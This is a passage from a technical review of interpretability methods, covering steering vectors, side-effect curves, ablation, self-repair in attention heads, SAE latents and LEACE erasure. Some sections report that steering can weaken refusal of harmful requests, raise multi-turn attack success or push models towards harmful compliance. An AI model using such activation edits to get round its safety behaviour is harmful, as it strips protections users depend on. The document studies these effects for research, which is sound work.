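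When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, it used the pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes relied mainly on pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. They had given the pathways strong effects on the answer, so these figures don't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the downstream test flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successes. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30 per cent of successes on verb agreement at the final token, but these came from a version of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the genuine signal.

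The low figure for GPT-2 and Pythia seems to conflict with the results of Tanyel and Ayvaz, who tested six small models, including both of these families. They found 4,300 locations where a learned direction changed the output but the whole vector had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, and about three quarters of their total ran through attention. Liu and Chen's test could miss these effects because it restricts only MLP neurons.

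### Steering vectors that don't scale or add

A steering vector's behaviour at one strength may not predict its other effects. People who hold the linear representation hypothesis usually also assume that a longer vector along a feature's direction means more of that feature, and that the sum of two features' vectors means both are present. In November 2026, Hewitt published a counterexample to each assumption. The first is a vector that steers for a different task at each of four strengths. For the second, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task.

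A single threshold can cause this. Suppose each of two vectors adds 1 to the input of a neuron that becomes active only above 1.5. Neither vector activates the neuron alone, but their sum does, and so does either vector at twice its strength. The neuron's output then appears suddenly, since neither vector produced any of it alone at its original strength.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt optimised them to have this effect, and optimising thousands of numbers may exploit combinations of activation values that never occur in normal use. Difference-in-means vectors and SAE directions are at least derived from activations that the model produced.

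Hewitt replies that gradient-trained vectors steer better, and that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also a strange object. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" formally and show that it excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist and that some directions may behave linearly.

The first part of this reply is weak, because a training objective can increase a vector's effect without making the vector more representative of the model's own computation. The second part has some independent support. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors from four methods into SAE latents, using 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The latents for the intended concept were among the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, no better than chance. Some of the mismatch may come from the SAEs, which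 often split concepts and can have poor labels.

Tanyel and Ayvaz's comparison suggests a partial definition, in which a direction is natural at a location if an interchange along it has about the same effect as swapping the whole vector. To first order, the difference-in-means vector meets this condition when all the pairs change the activations along one line and each class of input has its own answer. In their measurements inside the six small models, this vector came close to meeting the condition, while the direction found by DAS with cross-entropy usually didn't.

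But the direction through the dormant neuron would also meet this definition. The definition covers interchanges, whereas Hewitt added vectors at chosen strengths, which can move activations much further from their normal values. A difference-in-means vector that is natural in this sense could still have an unexpected effect at three times its usual strength or when combined with another vector, so researchers have to test the strengths and combinations they intend to use.

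## Measuring side effects at equal strength

Almost any unit will disturb unrelated behaviour if steered hard enough, so a comparison of side effects is fair only if the units have the same effect on the target behaviour. Using the same coefficient α for all of them doesn't ensure this. Khan and colleagues tested 100 SAE latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Steering with a coefficient of 3 raised refusals by at least 10 percentage points for 62 of the latents, but 12 had not reached this increase even at a coefficient of 20. In a comparison at 3, some latents would seem free of side effects only because they had hardly changed the model's behaviour.

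### Why the smaller cost can mislead

Suppose a model shows the target behaviour on 20 per cent of test prompts. Steering with unit A raises this to 80 per cent and lowers accuracy on unrelated questions by 6 percentage points. Steering with unit B raises it to 50 per cent and lowers accuracy by 2 points. B costs less in total and also less per point gained. But B has achieved only half as much, and these measurements don't reveal what it would cost at 80 per cent. That depends on how the cost grows:

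| Growth of cost | A at 50% | B at 50% | A at 80% | B at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gain | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| With the square of the gain | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Both rows fit the original measurements, but B is the safer choice in the first and A in the second. Side effects could also grow differently for the two units. If A's grew in proportion to the size of the change and B's with its square, B would be better for a small change and A for a large one. B might also never reach 80 per cent, because the model's text becomes unreadable first.

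### The curve of cost against effect

To compare units, a researcher tests each one at several strengths, from zero to the point where the text breaks down. Each test gives one point on a graph, with the effect on the target on the horizontal axis and the side effects on the vertical axis. The researcher then joins each unit's points into a curve. Neither axis shows the coefficient, so units with different scales can share a graph.

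If the application requires a certain effect, the researcher compares the heights of the curves at that point on the horizontal axis. If it limits side effects, the researcher finds the limit on the vertical axis and compares how large an effect each curve reaches before crossing it. When one curve is lower everywhere, its unit is the better choice for any goal. Testing each unit at a single strength can also be enough if one has both the larger effect and the smaller side effects, provided that weakening the intervention on that unit never increases its side effects.

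Real curves can steepen quickly. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped one latent in layer 6 of Phi-3 Mini to make the model refuse more harmful requests. They then tested its general knowledge (MMLU), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Clamp value | Harmful requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
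|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

Raising refusals by the first 32 points lowered the MMLU score by 10 points, and raising them by another 5 lowered it by 23 more. Reporting only the higher clamp value would make this latent look much worse than reporting only the lower one.

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the benchmarks, so the steered model didn't lose these points by refusing to answer. On MMLU, it chose answer C far more often than any other. Amplifying a philosophy latent could lower accuracy even further, so the damage isn't specific to refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, amplifying refusal raised the share of harmful requests refused from 60 to 80 per cent and lowered MMLU accuracy from 68 to 59 per cent. However, O'Brien and colleagues used fairly small SAEs and found their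 candidate latents for Phi-3 from a single refusal. A larger SAE might contain a latent that increases refusal with less loss of accuracy.

### What to measure

Each kind of side effect needs its own curve, because a unit can do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind of side effect | Possible measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of fluency | Perplexity of the steered responses | Fluent but wrong answers |
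| Loss of general ability | Accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K | Changes in opinions or social behaviour |
| Changes in related behaviours | Tests of similar behaviours that should stay the same | Changes on unusual or adversarial prompts |
| Changes on benign inputs | Distance between the steered and normal outputs | Whether the change does any harm |

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) reviewed the tests used by 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested fluency or general ability, as AxBench does by rating fluency. Only two tested related behaviours, one of them partially, and none tested whether those behaviours held up on unusual or adversarial prompts.

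That last test can reverse the conclusion. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The models stayed fluent and still answered from their training when given no text, but they also became more likely to follow irrelevant or misleading text. Steering to reduce excessive refusal had a similar hidden side effect.

Researchers should count broken text as a side effect instead of discarding it. Khan and colleagues removed degenerate responses, about 24 per cent of the total at layer 20, before calculating refusal rates. This makes sense for measuring the effect on refusal, but a side-effect curve based only on the remaining responses would understate the damage.

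For benign inputs, a common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities, *p*, and the steered ones, *q*:

KL = Σ p(token) log[p(token)/q(token)]

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives this measure for a difference-in-means vector in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, alongside a random direction of the same strength:

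| Strength | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.019 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.170 | 0.303 |
| Random direction | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.095 | 0.181 |

The random direction causes more than half as much change as the steering vector at every strength, so much of the disturbance may come from adding a vector of that length, whatever its direction. Random directions can also weaken safety behaviour, such as a model's refusal of harmful requests. Evaluations of every steering vector should therefore include safety tests, even if the vector is for a harmless change of style.

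A researcher needs two baselines to interpret side effects. Comparing the steered model with the unsteered one measures the total side effects for users, while comparing it with the same model steered along random directions of the same length shows how much of those effects is specific to the chosen unit. The second comparison needs several random directions, since some may do much more damage than others. If random directions weaken refusal just as much, the result isn't evidence of a link between the steered concept and safety, but the steered model is still less safe than the unsteered one.

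The tests also have to be large enough to detect small drops. At strength 20, the vector lowered MMLU accuracy from 42.3 to 40.0 per cent on 1,000 questions, a difference of about one standard error. A test of this size couldn't reliably detect unit B's 2-point drop. Counting how many answers changed from right to wrong, and from wrong to right, is more sensitive than treating the two runs as separate samples.

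Testing many behaviours raises the risk of false alarms. If steering changed none of 100 behaviours, about five would still appear to change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for changes nobody listed in advance. It gives the normal and steered models matching prompts and limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports.

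### Spillover between behaviours

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of this problem, tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, adding each latent's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. MMLU accuracy changed relatively little for any latent between −5 and 5, but fell sharply beyond that range.

Other behaviours did change within that range. Raising a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. An anti-abortion latent increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for a latent about immigration itself. A latent for "multiple perspectives" had welcome effects, reducing age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent at a strength of 5. Using the same range for all 29 latents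 doesn't make the comparison fair, because the latents have different effects at a strength of 5.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, carried out a broader test, with five methods that use single directions, three models and 17 datasets. They steered harmful compliance, hallucination or bias, then measured the other behaviours. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

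entanglement = √(mean of (score after steering − score before)²)

where the mean covers the datasets outside the target. If four scores change by 6, −2, 0 and 0 points, entanglement is √(40/4), or about 3.2. Squaring the changes makes improvements count as much as losses, so the formula measures disturbance rather than harm.

Social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging a conversation, were among the most affected, and one score fell by as much as 76 per cent. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 per cent on average. Some effects depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering towards harmful compliance severely damaged moral judgement in Llama but barely affected it in Qwen.

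Siu and colleagues rejected any direction that changed the output on neutral prompts too much, measured by KL divergence. This filter may explain the difference between the stable reasoning scores and the losses in Phi-3. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. Filtering on neutral prompts seems to protect general ability better than it protects social behaviour.

One likely cause of spillover is that behaviours share parts of activation space, as *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) argues. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) audited four debiasing techniques in ten models and found that reducing one bias can make others worse.

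Siu and colleagues also ranked methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement. This ratio doesn't compare them at equal effect. In the worked example, it is 10 for A and 15 for B, although A may have smaller side effects at 80 per cent. On bias, one method had ratios above 7 in two models despite small absolute effects. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that steering moved the target in the wrong direction, not that the side effects outweigh the benefit, as the paper suggests.

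Sometimes an intervention appears to work mostly because of a side effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. The steering reduced stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. This difference was not visible in the overall scores.

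Suppose, for example, that out of 100 answers from a model, 30 are stereotyped, 40 are neutral and 30 are unrelated to the question. If steering removes the unrelated answers and the others keep their proportions, about 43 in every 100 answers are now stereotyped and 57 are neutral. A score that counts neutral answers improves, even though stereotyped answers are also more common. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a reduction in stereotyping by reporting every category of answer.

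Raedler and colleagues use "intervention fidelity" to mean the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended. They hypothesize that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. Even if that explanation is wrong, their result is reason enough not to assume that side effects measured on a pretrained model will be the same after fine-tuning.

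### Edits on every token and conditional edits

Adding a vector, or clamping a latent to a high value as in the Phi-3 experiment, changes tokens whether or not the target concept is present. Ablating a latent is a conditional edit, because it changes nothing where the latent is inactive.

A researcher can also make an unconditional edit conditional. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate, *g*, to an existing edit, *T*:

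x′ = (1 − g)x + gT(x)

At each layer, a classifier trained on 32 toxic and 32 ordinary sentences takes the token's activation vector *x* and sets a gate *g* between 0 and 1. A gate of 0 leaves *x* unchanged, and a gate of 1 applies the whole edit.

One demonstration used a model steered away from bananas and prompted with the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. Without the gate, contrastive activation addition (CAA) made the model write about programming. With the gate, the model continued the story, even at twice the strength.

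Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also compared edits under the same limits on side effects. For each edit, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5 per cent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 per cent. The table gives the toxicity of the responses for CAA and inference-time intervention (ITI), both applied to the output of the attention layers.

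| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with gate | ITI | ITI with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 18.8% | 13.8% |

The gate helped in every case, and the full curves of toxicity against side effects led to the same conclusion. However, the researchers measured side effects on Wikipedia sentences and exam questions, where the gate should be nearly closed. These tests provide little evidence about the quality of responses to toxic prompts, where the gate is open.

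Suppose unit A's gate opens fully on 90 per cent of relevant inputs and 10 per cent of unrelated ones, and stays shut on the rest. The target behaviour then reaches 74 per cent instead of 80, and the average loss of accuracy on unrelated inputs falls from 6 points to 0.6. But accuracy still falls by 6 points on the unrelated inputs that open the gate. A researcher should therefore report how often unrelated inputs open the gate and measure side effects separately on those that do.

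Conditional steering also depends on distinguishing the inputs that should be steered from those that should not. When Siu and colleagues steered towards harmful compliance, a conditional version was as effective as unfiltered steering and had much less entanglement. It performed poorly on bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the neutral prompts used to set the threshold. It also left some spillover. In Llama, conditional steering against hallucination increased explicit bias and weakened refusal of harmful requests.

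### Predicting side effects before steering

Measuring a full curve for every latent in a dictionary takes a lot of compute. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether a latent's properties can be used to identify the better candidates beforehand. These properties include how closely its decoder direction resembles others, how often it is active together with other latents, and how strongly its direction affects the logits.

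Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models, adding each decoder direction once at the last token. To measure side effects, Duan counted the latents in a later layer whose activations changed by more than 0.05, then divided by the size of the change in the logits:

collateral per unit of effect = number of changed latents / size of logit change

Like effectiveness divided by entanglement, this ratio is a fair comparison only if side effects grow in proportion to the effect. Duan therefore also matched the groups by predicted effect. Duan fitted a regression model to some of the latents, used it to rank the others from clean to messy, and steered the latents at both ends of the ranking on new text.

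| Model | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The Llama result is the most convincing. The clean group had 26 per cent less collateral, and the two groups' average logit changes were almost equal, at 12.82 and 12.85. In GPT-2 the reduction was 13 per cent, but it shrank when Duan doubled the strength. The difference in Pythia could be due to chance, and the small difference in Gemma may partly reflect unequal effects.

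The most useful predictor also varied by model. In GPT-2, it was having close neighbours, which had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of later latents that changed. In other models, Khan and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours need smaller coefficients to increase refusal. Latents that are easier to steer may therefore have more side effects, although some of the correlation in GPT-2 may reflect larger effects at a fixed coefficient. Duan measured changes in later latents rather than in behaviour, so these predictions are better for shortening a list of candidates than for choosing among the last few.

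### Which comparisons matched the effect

Few studies that compare units or methods hold the effect on the target constant:

| Study | Comparison | Rule for choosing strength | Equal effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Latents and directions | Best overall score for each method | No |
| Goyal and Daumé | Five methods that use directions | Best balance on validation data for each method | No |
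| Siu and colleagues | Five methods that use directions | Settings from a search, with a KL filter | No |
| O'Brien and colleagues | One latent, 64 attention heads and a prompt | Two fixed clamp values for the latent | By coincidence, for one pair |
| Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues | Edits with and without a gate | Full curves and equal cost limits | Yes, by reading the curves |
| Duan | Clean and messy latents | Fixed coefficient, similar predicted effects | Roughly |
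| Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas | Sparse codes and raw activations | Fixed step size | Nearly |

Two interventions in the Phi-3 study happened to produce similar refusal rates, which allows a rough comparison between a latent and a set of components. As a baseline, O'Brien and colleagues made 64 attention heads attend more to a safety instruction in the prompt. The model then refused 91.6 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 90.7 per cent when the latent was clamped at 10. MMLU accuracy was also similar, at 56.3 per cent for the heads and 58.6 for the latent. But attacks spread over several turns succeeded 68 per cent of the time with the heads and 43 per cent with the latent, compared with 56 per cent without steering. The safety instruction alone produced only 69.5 per cent refusals, so its much smaller loss of accuracy isn't comparable with either.

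Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, provide a closer comparison. They trained models to write routes through a grid with walls, then steered them towards short, safe or long routes by changing the query vectors in one attention layer. One version used gradient steps to move the raw query activations towards the target, and the other did the same to an SAE's sparse code for those activations. Across three models and three targets, the two versions' success rates differed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The sparse version broke the rules of the grid less often in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 6.6 points.

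In a separate test, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared the SAE with an otherwise identical dense autoencoder. The sparse one penalises the absolute size of its activations (L1), which pushes many of them to zero, while the dense one penalises their squares (L2). During steering, the researchers measured how far the code drifted relative to the average codes of the two route types they weren't targeting. Both codes moved towards the target by similar amounts, but the dense one drifted up to 4.9 times as far. These distances are in each autoencoder's own code, so they don't measure side effects in the text. The lower rate of broken rules is more direct evidence for sparse codes.

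The same paper reports that, at "matched steering strength", steering queries causes less disturbance than steering the residual stream. Matched strength here means equal step size, but equal step sizes, like equal coefficients, can have different effects on the target.

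## Testing whether an ablation is complete

An ablation with few side effects may have removed too little. How much it must remove depends on which of three results the researcher claims. Here, a carrier is any unit that supplies the behaviour or the information behind it.

| Claimed result | Evidence for it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour stops | The output measure falls to its baseline on new prompts | The information, in a form that no longer reaches the output |
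| The ablation removes every carrier | Ablating further candidates has no more effect than ablating matched controls | Information that the behaviour doesn't use |
| Nobody can recover the information | Newly trained classifiers do no better than guessing | Information that only other kinds of classifier can read |

Information can remain readable inside a model even after the model's output changes. Some unlearned models, for example, no longer gave the right answers but still ranked them first at intermediate layers. Conversely, in "the keys to the cabinet", a researcher could make grammatical number unreadable at "cabinet" without changing the verb, if later heads get it from "keys" instead.

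### Why a null result proves little

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. Head B adds nothing while A is intact, but adds 2.5 when a researcher removes A.

| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Total | Cost of the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A researcher who ablated one head at a time would conclude that A matters slightly and B not at all. The separate ablations degrade performance by a total of 0.5, but ablating both heads together degrades it by 3.

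The figure of 0.5 correctly measures how much the output depends on A while B is available, but not how much A adds in a normal run. Ablating A while holding B at its normal output of 0 measures that contribution, and the output then falls by the full 3.

Ablating a unit can also have no effect because another unit always carries the same signal and either is enough, or because the test prompts don't require what the unit does. A null result therefore shows only that the behaviour still occurs without the unit on those prompts.

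### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output together, eight other heads contributed noticeably to the answer, though only four behaved like the missing ones. The original researchers suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

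In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original answer. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logits, so a layer that added 3 to the logit would appear to add only about 0.9.

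Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads, ordinary text and several model families. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's own contribution

For head A, this is −0.5 − (−3) = 2.5. In real models, the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the later parts overcorrected, and the right answer's logit rose after the ablation.

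Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final stream vector by a number *S* proportional to its size. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S′*, and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

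If the original logit is 10, the head adds 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling offsets 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. They examined the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 99 per cent with mean ablation and on 91 per cent with resample ablation.

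A newer result suggests that some compensation is part of normal processing. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about −0.2, and the cancellation grew and shrank with the earlier layer's output. If two outputs with this similarity have equal length, the later one cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Ablating the earlier layer then also removes the cancellation, so the residual stream loses only four fifths of what that layer wrote. The pattern didn't appear in GPT-2, so it can't explain the original backup heads.

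### Interaction effects in patching

Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that swapping one head at a time mixes the head's own effect with its interactions with the rest of the model. A researcher can remove the head's signal from a normal run by giving the head its value from a contrasting input. Or the researcher can restore the signal, by running the contrasting input and giving the head its normal value. The two effects are related by

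effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

Suppose neither A nor B adds anything on the contrasting input, so the logit is 0. Restoring A raises it to 3. Removing A from the normal run lowers the logit from 3 to 2.5. The interaction is the effect of removing A minus the effect of restoring it, 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, and its size is the part of A's effect that B masks. In the earlier example with "keys" and "key", both effects were 3, so the interaction was zero.

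Head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small is much like A. Restoring it raised the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 2.575, the largest effect among the model's 144 heads. Removing it lowered the difference by only 0.294, which ranks 12th, because the interaction was −2.281.

Restoring also misses some heads, those whose output is useful only in combination with others. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored the heads that detect the repeated name one at a time, they found almost no effect, though most of these heads ranked highly when removed. Researchers have to run both tests to find the heads that either one would miss.

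The size of the interaction depends partly on the inputs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the swap moves the head's output, how far the change of input moves everything that bypasses the head, and how sharply the later computation curves. In a verb agreement task whose paired sentences differ by one word, the two rankings of heads correlated at 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On the names task with less similar sentences, they correlated at 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

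Testing heads in groups reveals backup heads that swapping one head at a time misses. Removing head 2 of layer 10 reduced performance by 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 after the researchers had ablated the main name-copying heads. But for three of the four backup heads that behave like the main ones, the reduction hardly changed. A head can therefore perform the same function as the ablated heads without compensating for their loss.

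Ablating more heads can do less damage, so the ablation with the largest effect isn't necessarily the most complete. Ablating the 26 heads that researchers had identified as the circuit for this task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model slightly while the circuit is intact, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone.

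### Single latents and sets of latents

Ablating a single SAE latent can also leave a concept partly intact, because an SAE can split the concept among several latents, and some refusal latents stay dormant until a researcher ablates others. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents three kinds of speaker: the default assistant, a role-play persona and a character in a story the model writes. In a preliminary check, ablating one latent rarely changed the behaviour they had tied to it. They suggest that other latents carried part of the same concept, or that the model derived it again from other tokens. They therefore used steering to study the latents.

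Danilov and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they give no figures for the check, and some of the latents may not have been necessary. Steering can't settle whether they were, because it tests whether a latent can change a behaviour, not whether the behaviour depends on it. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions per layer at a similar scale, and 40 to 72 per cent of these had a consistent effect on the text. None of the random directions made characters behave like the assistant, so the evidence for latents with that effect is stronger.

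Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated whole sets. They used four tasks in which Gemma 2 2B has to follow a pattern in the prompt, and three kinds of SAE: ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes. For each combination they selected latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of examples, then ablated them together at the last token. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place and tested only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. These are five of the 12 results:

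| Task | SAE | Latents ablated | Accuracy | Accuracy with matched random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word that followed a sequence | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copy the word that followed a sequence | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Give the label for a set of words | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |

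Across all 12 combinations, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 points, always more than with random latents that were active about as often and as strongly. This is good evidence that the sets matter, but not that every latent in them does.

A larger set of latents wasn't always more complete. On the invented categories, ablating 78 latents of the ReLU SAE did much less damage than ablating 20 of the Matryoshka SAE. The 90 per cent rule may have excluded important latents in the ReLU SAE. For instance, if three latents each handle a third of the examples, none would pass.

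Danilov and colleagues didn't report ablating sets. Hoang and colleagues also ablated latents one at a time, but to study how the logits changed from prompt to prompt, and they measured accuracy only for whole sets. The contrast between the two studies may therefore be partly due to their different models, behaviours and measures. A direct comparison would involve ablating each latent alone, then the whole set, then the whole set except one latent, with each latent spared in turn. If ablating single latents has little effect, ablating the whole set has a large effect, and sparing any one latent preserves most of the behaviour, then the latents are backups for each other.

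### Full states, latents and probe directions in a reasoning model

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compares ablations of three sizes of unit in a 27-million-parameter model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. On sudoku, zeroing the whole high-level state at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, while ablating 50 SAE latents lowered it by 3.6. Linear probes detected broken sudoku rules with about 88 per cent accuracy, but ablating the directions they used had little effect, about the same as ablating random directions.

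It would be wrong to infer from this that latents are better units than directions, because the three interventions remove very different amounts. The 50 most active latents also had no more effect than 50 random ones:

| Puzzle and measure | Top 50 latents | Random 50 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes, valid paths | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| ARC-AGI-2, correctly coloured cells | +1.27 | +1.28 |

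Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the whole state. But their procedure passes the edited SAE reconstruction to the next step, and they don't mention adding the reconstruction error back. If they left it out, the omission would have disturbed the model in the same way whichever latents they ablated. This could also explain why ablating the top and random sets of latents lowered sudoku accuracy by almost the same amount, 29.64 and 29.63 points, in a version of the model trained with a different method. Running the unedited reconstruction through the model would show how much of the damage comes from the SAE itself.

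An output measure can also miss a failure. In the mazes, zeroing the high-level state hardly changed the share of correct cells on the path, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 points because one wrong cell can break a path.

### Linear erasure with LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) proves that giving every class the same average activation is necessary and sufficient to prevent any linear classifier from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess. The LEACE method does this while changing the activations as little as possible.

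One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at the class's mean activation. The theorem covers convex losses, such as cross-entropy. With these losses, variation around the average output can't reduce the average loss, so the classifier does no better than if every example sat at its class mean. If all the class means are equal, the classifier's output at the mean is the same for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well.

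For two classes, let *δ* be the difference between their means, *μ* the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. LEACE then amounts to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The edit moves each activation vector only along the difference-in-means direction, δ, so one dimension is enough at a given layer. The distance it moves each vector depends on the vector's projection onto a different direction, Σ⁻¹δ, which accounts for correlations between activation dimensions.

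Suppose two equally common classes have means of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Across both classes, each coordinate has a variance of 2, and the covariance between them is 1. Ordinary projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with half the second coordinate, the best linear estimate of the first coordinate that doesn't use the class. Both edits make the class means equal, but the average squared change is 2 with projection and 1.5 with LEACE.

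With more classes, LEACE needs to remove at most one dimension fewer than the number of classes. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. The older method, which repeatedly trains a classifier and projects out the directions it uses, removed 360, and a new classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where the information matters most. Erasing it at a single layer did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with the older method, which probably removed much else besides parts of speech.

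### What equal means leave behind

Suppose that along some direction, class A's activations are +3 or −3 equally often, and class B's are +1 or −1 equally often. Both classes have mean zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the absolute value still separates the classes perfectly, since it is 3 for A and 1 for B. Two ReLU neurons can compute it, so the model's next MLP layer could still use the information.

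Even a linear classifier can do better than guessing here. One that assigns everything above +2 to A and everything else to B misclassifies only the −3s, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about convex losses rather than accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly argues that a linear score can tend to rank one class above the other even when their means are equal.

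Two groups can also have equal means overall but different means within each kind of input. Suppose the reading is +1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of each. The average is zero for both women and men, but among nurses alone the reading identifies gender perfectly. This may help explain a result in *LEACE*, where researchers erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. A measure of how differently a profession classifier treated women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised it to 0.158.

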